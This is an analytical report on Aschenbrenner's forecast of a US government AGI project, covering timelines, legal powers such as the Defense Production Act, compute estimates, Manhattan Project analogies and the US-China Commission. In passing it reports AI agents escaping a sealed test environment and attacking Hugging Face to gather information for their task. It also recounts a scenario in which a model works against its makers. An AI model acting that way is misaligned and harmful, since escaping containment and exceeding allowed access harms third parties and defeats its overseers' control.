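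Forecasters with two more years of data still had trouble with this step. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes about half the time. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, had used the trend in time horizons to predict when an Automated Coder would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading developer would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. But in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that they did not know what time horizon an Automated Coder would require, or whether any finite one would be enough. They had started using other evidence, such as how much AI speeds up programmers. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the same trend, listed three possibilities, at least one of which had to be true: models could reach top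 scores on the benchmarks without reaching AGI, the recent pace would slow, or AGI was on course for the late 2020s. Aschenbrenner's extrapolation holds only if the first two are false.

### His milestones and the figures for 2026

Aschenbrenner's dated milestones are easier to check. He forecast that big technology companies would have AI revenue of more than $100 billion a year by 2025 or 2026. In 2026 Epoch AI put the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alone at a rate of $100 billion a year, and cited an estimate of nearly $200 billion for the whole generative AI market. A yearly rate is a projection from recent sales, not a total of a year's actual sales. Aschenbrenner also left it unclear whether he meant each company or all of them together. If he meant all of them together, the forecast came true on time.

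Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would beat people with PhDs at problem-solving by the same deadline. In 2024 he pointed to GPQA, a set of very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. PhDs answering in their own field scored about 80 per cent, while those from other sciences did little better than chance even with half an hour and access to Google. The best model he cited scored about 60 per cent, and he expected models to master the test within a generation or two. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard of his predictions, GPT-5 scored 88.4 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 94.3 per cent. These results clearly support his forecast about exams, but they don't test whether models that do well on exams can also do people's jobs.

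The other two milestones were not due until 2027 or 2028. One was a model trained on a cluster costing more than $100 billion. Epoch AI estimated capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion, but that money was spread over many companies, and the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Total spending therefore does not show that any one developer will have a training cluster of that size in time.

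The last milestone, the wide automation of software engineering and other office work, matters most for his argument. Staff at Anthropic told METR in 2026 that AI was helping with their research far more than it was doing research by itself, although there were signs that this would soon change. In informal polls, those using the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual workers does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Participants in a wider survey of AI use reported much smaller effects, estimating that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, and METR suspected that even these estimates might be too high (METR, 2026).

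### Where forecasts stood at the end of 2026

The newest evidence came from the same investigation of Anthropic, which lasted from August to October. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), investigators tried to measure how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI, the process that Aschenbrenner expected to become an intelligence explosion. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80 per cent of the speed-up.

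There are good reasons to be cautious about this number. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that the benchmark index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

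The AI Futures Project changed its forecast within a week. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a Superhuman AI Researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress, had given this a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. In November, all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that by the end of 2027 there would be AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

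The first of these milestones is close to the AI researcher Aschenbrenner describes. The second is well beyond what this report means by AGI, which only requires AI to match skilled people, so a forecast for AGI itself might be somewhat earlier.

Serious forecasters had returned to his date after two years in which many people expected it to slip. But their forecast is shakier than the post's confident title suggests. Even the fastest version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's estimate. When they adjusted the model to match, it predicted a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027, whereas their simpler extrapolations ranged from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. They could not determine why the model had been wrong, and said they had published quickly because the subject was urgent. One company's heavily redacted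 data had moved the forecast by a year or more, so the next such report could easily move it again.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, also took its findings very seriously. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it will compound is uncertain. METR's investigators saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but they had changed their minds about the possible obstacles several times and had little confidence in that conclusion.

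All of these people are among those who expect AGI soonest. Lindsay put the chance of AGI in 2027 at approximately zero. The AI Futures Project's own forecasts were later until recently. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder, an easier milestone than replacing researchers, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### How the government enters in "AI 2027"

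In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published "AI 2027", a month-by-month story about the arrival of superintelligence. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, and that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. A story this detailed is very unlikely to be right about everything, so it is more useful as a picture of how events might fit together than as an exact forecast.

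In the story, China steals the leading American company's model weights in early 2027, and the White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team. In October, someone leaks a memo warning that the newest model may be working against its makers. After a public outcry, the government expands its contract with the company and sets up a joint oversight committee of officials and executives. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs down when employees protest. The story has two endings, depending on whether the committee decides to race ahead or slow down.

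Aschenbrenner also expected a theft to alarm Washington. But in his Project, companies merge and Congress provides trillions of dollars, while the officials in "AI 2027" get their committee seats through a contract with a single company, and only after AI systems are already doing most of the research. The government there has a say over superintelligence without having organised an effort to build it, and the fear of losing control of the AI matters as much as the fear of China.

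Most of what can be measured has moved more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. Yet in November the AI Futures Project calculated from METR's figures that AI's contribution to AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. If both estimates are right, models are less capable than predicted but are already speeding up research more than predicted. That combination is odd, and one of the estimates may well be wrong.

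### What a delay would change

Aschenbrenner did not treat 2027 as certain. He wrote that "the error bars are large", and in *Situational Awareness* he granted that regulation "may be appropriate" if AI develops more slowly. In that case, his safety argument for a government project would be much weaker. His worries about Chinese spies and chief executives with too much power depend less on speed, since they would apply to any sufficiently powerful system.

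His argument depends more on how quickly AI improves after AGI than on when AGI arrives. If an intelligence explosion began in 2033 and was over within a year, regulators would face the emergency he described, and his argument would still hold, though his dates would be wrong. But ordinary regulation would have a chance to work if AGI took a decade to become much more capable than people, even if it arrived in 2027 as he predicted.

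He also thought that any delay might be very long. In an addendum headed "It's this decade or bust", he argued that the rapid growth in effective compute comes largely from changes that can happen only once. Companies can increase their spending on a model from $1 million to $100 billion or even $1 trillion, but after that the size of the economy will keep them from continuing to multiply their budgets. The gains from designing chips specially for AI also mostly won't repeat. He expected a "slow slog" after the early 2030s if AGI had not arrived by then. Epoch AI described a related limit. The leading developers have been expanding partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, and once they have most of them, they can grow only as fast as the total supply.

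People could also choose to delay AGI. The AI Futures Project called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. In September 2026, Amodei publicly asked frontier developers to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. A government would probably have to enforce any serious slowdown among rival companies, so Washington might end up overruling their chief executives to delay AGI.

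## What counts as a government AGI project

Forecasters who wanted to bet on Aschenbrenner's prediction had to decide what would make it true. *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*, a prediction market, requires a US government project that moves at least 200 researchers to a secure location, is mainly a national security project, and spends a trillion dollars on computing power before the market closes. *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"* uses a much looser question copied from the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. A government can satisfy it by putting $10 billion into a new lab, nationalizing an existing one worth more than that, or forcing several smaller ones to merge, but not by handing out the same money in many small grants.

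The two questions can resolve differently for the same event. If the US government bought Anthropic and left its researchers in their San Francisco offices, Carlini's question would resolve to yes and the market's to no. If the president could decide which models Anthropic trained, but the government neither bought the company nor moved its researchers, both questions would probably resolve to no. Yet this arrangement comes much closer to the government being "at the helm" than a trillion dollars of subsidies would.

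### Four tests

The government's role in an AGI project is clearer when split into four questions: who owns the developer, who decides what it trains and releases, who pays, and who controls access to its people, sites and secrets. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on protecting such a project from Chinese espionage, also treats ownership, funding and security as separate problems.

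Ownership is the easiest criterion to check but probably the least useful, because a state can own non-voting shares in a company or control one without owning any of it. This is one reason the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies, as the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns.

The test of who decides matters most, but it covers both the power to stop a company from doing something and the power to direct what it builds. An aviation regulator can stop an airline from flying an unsafe plane, but it can't order Boeing to design a bigger one. The power to stop also varies a lot. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compared the federal testing schemes that OpenAI and Anthropic had proposed eight days apart. Under Anthropic's scheme, the government could block or reverse the release of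 a model that failed its tests, whereas the evaluator in OpenAI's scheme couldn't block a release.

The key question about funding is who bears the risk. When the Pentagon buys access to a finished model, it is a customer, and the developer's investors still lose money if the next model disappoints. When it pays for the training run itself, taxpayers take that risk, and officials have a much stronger claim to decide what the run is for.

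Access means who may enter the building, read the research, copy the model weights, and quit. A developer could get all its money from investors and still do its most advanced work at a site the government guards, with staff the government has vetted.

A government AGI project should meet at least three conditions: officials can direct what one or more frontier developers train and release, they can make a reluctant chief executive comply, and they are using that power to get AGI built. Government ownership and public funding are optional. A government that took control to stop the work would meet the first two conditions but not the third. A strong regulator could order the three-month delay in Aschenbrenner's example, but it would not be running a project either. Control of access is not part of this minimum, but Aschenbrenner would hardly have recognized an effort without it as the Project,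 since he thought security alone was enough to make a government project necessary.

### From a task force to state ownership

Most of the forms that people have in mind when they talk about a project pass some of these tests and fail others.

| Form | Who owns | Who decides | Who pays | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership | State | State | State, plus any sales | State |
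| Merged consortium | Companies, perhaps with the state | Depends on its charter | Both | State, in Aschenbrenner's version |
| Defence contracting | Company | State, for what it orders | State, for what it orders | State, for classified work |
| Compulsion under the Defense Production Act | Company | State, one order at a time | State, as buyer | Company |
| Soft nationalization | Company | Shared, and shifting to the state | Mostly company | Shared |
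| Licensing and export orders | Company | Company, subject to a veto | Company | State, for foreign access |
| Minority equity stake | Mostly private investors | Company, unless the shares carry a veto | Mostly company | Company |
| Advisory task force | Company | Company | Company | Company |

Only state ownership clearly qualifies as a government AGI project. A task force doesn't qualify, though it may lead to a project, since the Manhattan Project also started with a committee that did very little. Whether the forms between these two qualify depends on details that a press release is likely to leave out.

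Aschenbrenner mainly expected something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Defense contracts can support a project of that size. He notes in Situational Awareness that Boeing's B-29 bomber cost more to develop than the atomic bomb. These contracts also give the government control over a product, because it sets the requirements, pays for the development and can forbid sales to anyone else. Boeing can sell its stealth fighters only to the government, though it can sell airliners to anyone.

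However, a frontier developer's main product looks more like the airliner. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their revenue from customers outside defence. A contract for a special military model would give the Pentagon control of that model, but the company would still control the one everybody else uses. The Boeing form would pass the test of who decides only if it covered the most capable general model and the developer accepted limits on selling it.

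Whether a merged consortium counts as a government project also depends on who runs it. If the companies merged and their executives ran the result with an official or two present, it would be a larger private developer rather than a government project. Aschenbrenner's precedent for a voluntary merger was the commitments that developers made to the White House in 2023. This precedent is weak because those commitments left each company independent, which a merger would not.

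Equity stakes have attracted a lot of attention because governments have started to take them. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, pointed to Washington's stake in the chip maker Intel and to reports that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of its shares. He argued that nationalization begins with stakes, subsidies, dependence on government purchases and export controls, so that by this definition it had already begun. But a definition this wide makes Aschenbrenner's forecast true almost whatever happens. Kalash himself wanted the stakes to be passive, in a separate fund with few or no voting rights, and he saw that a state which owned part of an AI company might become less willing to investigate it. A stake like that could leave the government with less control than it had as a mere regulator. (A "golden share", which carries a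 veto over major decisions, would be different.)

### Soft nationalization

*Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 paper from the research group Convergence Analysis, presents the best-developed alternative to a single Project. The group expected Washington to gain control of frontier developers gradually, using more policy levers as its national security fears grew. The paper lists 13 sets of levers. Some are mild, such as reporting rules or a permanent government liaison at the company. Others let officials approve large training runs in advance, take seats on the board, or choose executives, as the government did at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008.

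One of its imagined scenarios shows how the levers might combine. In 2029, US intelligence agencies learn that China seems to be developing swarms of drones that could fight without human help. The US government responds by requiring security clearances for key researchers, controlling exports of their findings, making developers devote substantial resources to military work, and putting its own representatives on their boards. The companies' ownership doesn't change, but officials control much of the access and have a say over what gets built. They would have the final say if they held a majority of board seats.

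Convergence Analysis gave several reasons why the US government would probably stop short of owning AI developers. Officials mostly believe that private competition put the country ahead in AI. Several developers belong to companies worth more than a trillion dollars, whose other businesses depend on the same models. The government can also get what it wants for national security without the cost and lawsuits that ownership would bring.

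One commenter replied that these obstacles matter only while AI looks like a normal technology. He thought that if the government became extremely worried about superintelligence, it would resolve the legal and funding problems, and the result would be full nationalization or something indistinguishable. His point is mostly political, since a frightened Congress can rewrite the laws that stand in the way. The paper's defenders answered that owning AI differs from controlling it, and that Washington probably wants only certain kinds of control, for example over cyberweapons and over what reaches China. They also doubted that politicians would go from ordinary regulation to nationalization within a couple of months.

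Convergence Analysis and Aschenbrenner disagree less than it seems. Convergence Analysis describes him as predicting that the government would nationalize all frontier research, but he wrote that the Project need not involve literal nationalization. They do disagree about whether the change will come gradually or "all at once", and whether the companies will stay separate. "Soft nationalization" can describe nearly anything from a reporting rule to a government-appointed chief executive, so, like "some form" of project, it needs a threshold. That threshold lies above inspections and ordinary contracts and below government direction of the main training runs.

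### What the law can compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to mobilize industry for war. In the essay *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have since used the act as a general-purpose tool to subsidize favoured industries. Several of the act's powers could matter for AI.

The strongest power in the Defense Production Act lets the president make a company accept a government order and fill it before any others. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. This would work well for hardware. The government could, for example, require Nvidia to ship chips to a federal data centre before supplying its private customers. jhallard notes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that governments have mostly used the Act to redirect physical capital and manufacturing,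 and that frontier developers increasingly resemble heavy industry, with their land, turbines and enormous stocks of computing power.

The Act's power over models is much less clear. An order for more of a service that the developer already sells is the easy case. An order for the same model without the developer's usual restrictions on use is harder, because the rules generally let a supplier refuse a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, and lawyers can argue over whether a ban on autonomous weapons is such a term. An order to train a model that the company has never offered is harder still. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein 2026), written after the Pentagon had threatened the company with the Act, concludes that the answer depends on the exact demand and that the law's ambiguities could help either side. Some experts cited by AP thought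 that using the Act this way would be unprecedented and open to challenge in court. Even if the government won, it would get only a product, and it would need a new order for every decision if it wanted to run the developer this way.

The Act also lets the government pay to expand production, and it provides for "voluntary agreements" among companies. President Trump used such agreements for munitions in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* explains that they let companies cooperate in ways that competition law might otherwise forbid. That would be useful to a consortium of AI developers, which would face antitrust trouble. But the government can't force companies to join, and the munitions arrangement took about nine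 months to launch even though the companies were already used to working for the Pentagon. That could be too slow for an intelligence explosion, during which Aschenbrenner expected the situation to change every week.

The Defense Production Act's provision for voluntary agreements is permanent. Its powers to place priority orders and to fund production expire together unless Congress renews them. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reported in October that the administration was turning to the Act's funding to increase fuel production, so the power to place priority orders was presumably also in force.

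The Act no longer contains a power to seize property, which Congress let lapse in 1953. In 1952, President Truman had tried to take over the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do so without authority from Congress. Taking ownership of an AI company against its will would therefore require a new law, as well as fair compensation under the Constitution. *The Nationalization of AI Labs* adds that strict licensing or caps on computing power might also entitle owners to compensation if they made private AI development unviable, though courts seldom side with owners in such cases. It also points out that researchers could leave. If they did, the government could end up having paid for little more than buildings and chips.

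The government's control of secrets has a similar gap. Officials can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls, and they can make clearances a condition of a contract. They can't normally classify what OpenAI discovers with its own money. Nuclear weapons are an exception because the Atomic Energy Act makes a weapon design secret no matter who thinks of it. AI has no equivalent law, so without an agreement with the developer, the constant monitoring and limits on leaving that Aschenbrenner describes would have little legal basis.

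Export controls can stop a company from sending chips or sensitive technology abroad, and may require it to get a licence before showing that technology to a foreign employee, even in California. The main statute, from 2018, has no expiry date, but it doesn't let officials decide what a developer trains. A general requirement to get a licence before training a model would take new legislation. The Pentagon can also declare a company a supply-chain risk, which drives away defence customers but doesn't give officials power to run the company. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article for War on the Rocks, reports that courts found the Pentagon's use of this power against Anthropic unlawful.

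Under existing law, a president could quickly get chips, electricity and extra access to models. Directing a developer that refused to cooperate would probably require Congress, so the prediction depends more on legislation or developers' consent than the word "inevitable" implies.

### How large a national training run could be

The case for a project is partly that a government could do more with the available hardware. Berg and Ho (2025) tried to quantify this for Epoch AI in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* They imagined the US government starting a project that pools private computing power and costs a similar share of the economy to the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. They assumed ample money and political support, and did not predict that any of this would happen.

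By their reckoning, the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, 0.4 per cent, would come to about $122 billion a year today. For Apollo they used 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion. (The New Atlantis gives 0.4 per cent for both. Berg and Ho count all the money that went to NASA, which may explain the difference.)

Suppose the government spends the larger sum every year for three years and then trains one model for 100 days. The number of calculations it could use is roughly:

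0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

The 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with chips getting 30 per cent better value each year. A dollar's worth of chips can do 2.2 × 10¹⁰ calculations a second, and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds. Chips in a training run achieve about 0.4 of their theoretical speed. The final 2 comes from using less precise numbers.

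Berg and Ho checked this against a second scenario, in which the project takes over most of the AI chips that American companies were already on course to own. Those chips would be equivalent to 27 million Nvidia H100s, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027 lies between the two estimates. It is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest training run when they wrote. They thought the project would bring a run of that size forward by about two years. Half of that gain would come from pooling chips alone, which would give the project four or five times as much computing power as the largest private effort.

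The chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought this was manageable because developers already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to have its equipment orders filled first. They also suggested using the Act to requisition electricity from nearby plants. That seems optimistic now that the Act no longer allows requisitioning, though allocation orders might achieve something similar.

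They raise two more serious doubts themselves. A war over Taiwan, which is one of the likelier reasons for a national project, would threaten the supply of chips. Developers also normally scale up in stages, running experiments to find out what breaks, so a 500-fold jump might take much longer than the hardware alone would require. The first calculation has also become weaker with time, because it required three years of spending from 2025 and a project that starts in 2027 would have missed the earlier purchases. Pooling private chips remains more plausible because companies kept buying them.

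### How far the Manhattan Project is a guide

Spending used to be the most natural part of the comparison with the Manhattan Project, but it is now one of the least helpful. The New Atlantis observed in 2025 that Stargate, a private data-centre venture of OpenAI and its partners, had promised about $100 billion a year, roughly the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project. By 2026, capital spending on AI was close to $1 trillion, about eight times that share. Only the government would pay for an atomic bomb in 1942, but matching the bomb's budget today could add relatively little to AI spending. The government's distinctive contribution would be to make rival companies pool their resources.

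Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, thinks the Manhattan Project and the AI boom are different kinds of undertaking because of where their money comes from. He describes AI as the product of "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". As a colleague of his pointed out, stopping the AI boom might crash the stock market, which cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have done. Officials therefore have a strong reason to avoid frightening investors, and a government takeover could easily frighten them. If private investors withdrew, Congress would have to replace a trillion dollars a year, far more than Roosevelt requested.

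The state's role was different too. Companies such as DuPont and Chrysler worked on the bomb, but a commentary in the South China Morning Post stresses that the federal government was its undisputed owner, whereas in AI the government has become a "mere tenant". CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes the Army's part as creating and securing the space in which scientists could work. A modern government could do the same for private researchers. This part of the comparison helps Aschenbrenner most, because it shows that Washington doesn't have to be good at AI research to run a project. But in the 1940s the Army built the sites first and the scientists came to them, while today's AI researchers already have well-paid jobs at sites the government doesn't own.

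Secrecy would be harder to reproduce. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI?* argues that the Manhattan Project's thin civilian oversight depended on wartime, and that competition with China, however intense, isn't a war. Aschenbrenner conceded in a footnote that his main scenario also departs from nuclear practice, in which private companies help make parts of nuclear weapons but the government never lets them possess a finished one. His version of the Project would leave companies much closer to the finished weapon, and he called it "unprecedentedly privatized" for something in the same class as weapons of mass destruction.

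An atomic bomb has one use, and only for governments, whereas AI can also do ordinary work such as writing contracts and finding bugs. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* grants Aschenbrenner's premises about investment, AGI and military importance but doubts his conclusion. Electricity, steel and computers were all essential to modern armies, yet the American government mostly bought them from private suppliers. A Foreign Affairs essay, translated by Minval Politika, argues that AI is also harder to control, because its ingredients are far harder to track than nuclear materials and it is spreading through almost every industry.

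Gibbons compares the chief executives of AI companies, who decide whether to release their models, with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. She thinks the comparison shows the danger of leaving such decisions to one person. In her view it breaks down because the executives answer to investors, while a president answers to voters, can be impeached, and may face officers who refuse an unlawful order. This supports Aschenbrenner's complaint about the chain of command but complicates his remedy, because the nuclear chain of command he admired also ends with one person. Some members of Congress want to change that, and it makes most Americans uneasy, according to polls Gibbons cites. A project could therefore pass the test of who decides and still leave superintelligence exposed to one bad decision.

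Gibbons's other objection concerns "surety", the Pentagon's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. Governments guard every warhead, but AI companies make money by getting their models to as many people as possible. The models can also be harder to contain than a warhead. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly sealed environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face to get information for their task. Gibbons concludes that every developer needs binding rules, and perhaps delays before releasing more capable models, neither of which requires the government to build AGI.

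Aschenbrenner answered people who thought AI was too useful to treat as a weapon by saying that "nuclear technology was dual-use too". The government first developed the chain reaction and kept the bombs, and private companies later built civilian power stations. He expected superintelligence to follow the same order.

He is right that civilian uses don't rule out state control. But this time the civilian product came first, millions of people use it, and its sales help to pay for the next model. Washington would have to take the product away from them, or at least withhold the next version, which is politically much harder than never having released it. Nuclear technology was also easier to divide into civilian and military uses. Power stations typically run on uranium enriched to about 3 to 5 per cent, and bombs need about 90 per cent, so inspectors have something to measure. With AI, the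 same model weights can help a company find holes in its software and help a spy break in.

It may be possible to partly divide AI as well. Developers have begun to hold back their most dangerous capabilities. Gibbons mentions that Anthropic at first shared its Claude Mythos 5 model only with trusted organizations, so that they could fix weaknesses in their software. A government could similarly reserve the strongest models for itself and a few approved users, and let companies sell weaker ones to everyone else, much like Boeing's split between fighters and airliners. This would work only while the weaker models were not dangerous themselves, and they have been improving quickly.

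## The Manhattan Project recommendation and the race with China

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission works for Congress, not the president. Michael Kuiken, one of its members, traced its origins to 2000 in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*. Congress was approving normal trade relations with China, which was about to join the World Trade Organization, and wanted somebody to watch both Beijing and the executive branch afterwards. Party leaders in the House and Senate appoint the twelve commissioners. In most years they hold six hearings, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat, and publish a report of about 800 pages. Another member, Leland Miller, said the Commission looks for future problems because plenty of people in Washington already work on current ones.

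For its 2024 report, the Commission heard 59 expert witnesses, received classified briefings and made 32 recommendations, marking ten as especially important. All twelve commissioners voted for the report, but it also covered Taiwan, the Middle East and unsafe consumer goods, so the vote doesn't show that all twelve were enthusiastic about AGI. The Commission can't spend money, write regulations or give orders to the Pentagon, and Congress can ignore its advice.

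### What the Commission asked for

The Commission's top recommendation was that Congress create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission's definition of AGI combines two standards, matching people and surpassing the best of them, so the people running the programme might not know when they had finished.

The Commission then named two measures. One was authority and funding for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress usually provides money one year at a time, so a company that builds a data centre for the government risks losing its only customer. A multiyear contract reduces that risk.

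The other measure was a "DX rating" for items in the AI ecosystem. The Pentagon can give an order one of two priority ratings under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which implements part of the Defense Production Act. A supplier must fill an order rated DO before any ordinary commercial order, and an order rated DX before both. Most military purchases are rated DO. The Pentagon keeps DX for the few programmes it considers most urgent, such as the Columbia-class nuclear missile submarines.

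Suppose a factory can make ten large transformers this year and has promised all ten to an electricity company. An army base orders four with a DO rating, and an AI data centre orders eight with a DX rating. The data centre gets its eight, the base gets the remaining two, and the electricity company waits.

A DX rating, the top priority rating, could speed up an AI project considerably, because transformers, turbines and chips all have long waiting lists. But "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" could cover almost anything in a data centre, and a top rating is only useful while few orders have it. When two DX orders conflict, the supplier generally starts with the one due first, so an order for a data centre could delay a missile submarine that needs the same part.

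The Commission set no budget or deadline. It didn't say which agency would run the programme, where the work would happen, who would own the model weights, or who would decide what to do with an AGI once it existed. It also attached no safety conditions, such as tests a model must pass before its developer trains a larger one.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission was far more precise about drones than it had been about AGI. In its *2025 Report to Congress*, it proposed a drone factory that the government would own and a contractor would run, specified how to choose the contractor, and called for designs that could reach the armed forces within 12 to 24 months.

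Kuiken, who had put the AGI idea to his fellow commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the programme would have to use contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also relied on contracts with industry. Both did, but the government owned the bomb that the Manhattan Project built. A president could follow the Commission's recommendation to the letter by giving OpenAI and Anthropic very large contracts and leaving their chief executives in charge, but that wouldn't be a government AGI project in the sense used here.

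Axios also asked about the danger of people losing control of AGI. Kuiken accepted that there were risks to confront, but said he would rather the US government had the capability than the Chinese government. That preference is reasonable if governments can control what they build, but which government builds AGI matters much less if they can't. Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, said he would worry more if America were complacent while China surged ahead.

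### The evidence in the 2024 report

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, defended the recommendation to Reuters by saying that "China is racing towards AGI". Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large defence contracts. The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the report for evidence that China was racing to AGI and found none. The report had 793 pages and 344 endnotes, but it mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the sections recommending that the United States race to build it. Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment.

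Lovely also found mistakes that suggested nobody with much knowledge of AI had checked the draft. The report refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI a closed model when it is a company. One reader replied that such errors hardly matter, because someone who gets product names wrong can still be right that AGI would be enormously important. That may be so, but judging China's intentions is a separate matter that requires evidence.

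Lovely compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The warning helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens.

Elsewhere, the 2024 report found that the United States led in AI models, total computing power and the advanced chips that AI needs, while China was making rapid progress and running numerous efforts to develop advanced models. These findings could justify protecting the US lead, but they don't show that China was trying to build AGI first.

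Kuiken's argument didn't depend on such evidence. He told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than they had thought. Some precedents support him. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and weeks later the CIA, still unaware of the test, thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many people with R1, a reasoning model close to the best American ones.

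This rule is flawed because no evidence could count against it. America should race if China announces an AGI programme, but also if China announces nothing, since it may be hiding one. The Commission reasoned the same way about quantum computers in its 2025 report, where it "presumes that China is actively racing" to build machines that can break codes and is probably concealing its best work. Assuming the worst can be sensible when the precaution is cheap, but an AGI programme intended to win a race with China is very expensive and could also persuade Beijing to start one.

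The commissioners may have seen relevant intelligence in their classified briefings, but neither Helberg nor Kuiken cited any in these remarks. Outsiders therefore have to judge the claim on the public evidence.

### What China is trying to build

China's best-known statement of its AI aims is a 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Lovely noted that the plan's target for the industry was one trillion yuan, then worth much less than $200 billion. Anyone who expected AGI by 2030 would presumably have expected the industry to be worth far more. Critics of this argument say the plan is weak evidence of what China's leaders think today, because almost everyone has changed their mind about AI since 2017.

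Later policy also suggests, however, that China is more focused on applying AI than on building AGI. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its "AI+" initiative, which sets targets for using AI in science, industry, public services and government. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers wanted a general-purpose technology that would improve factories, hospitals, laboratories and schools, as well as the armed forces and security services, and that AGI was not their goal. He described China as running several AI races at once, over how efficient models are, how widely people use them, and how well they work in robots and other machines.

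Luong (2026), one of the Commission's own policy analysts, had reached a similar view a month earlier in the working paper *Two Loops*. The paper contrasts the AGI of the 2024 recommendation with what Chinese documents call *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators often render this as "artificial general intelligence", but the Chinese term puts "general" before "artificial" and means AI with broad abilities, not necessarily AI as intelligent as a person. An American who reads in translation that a Chinese ministry supports AGI may therefore think the ministry has promised much more than it has.

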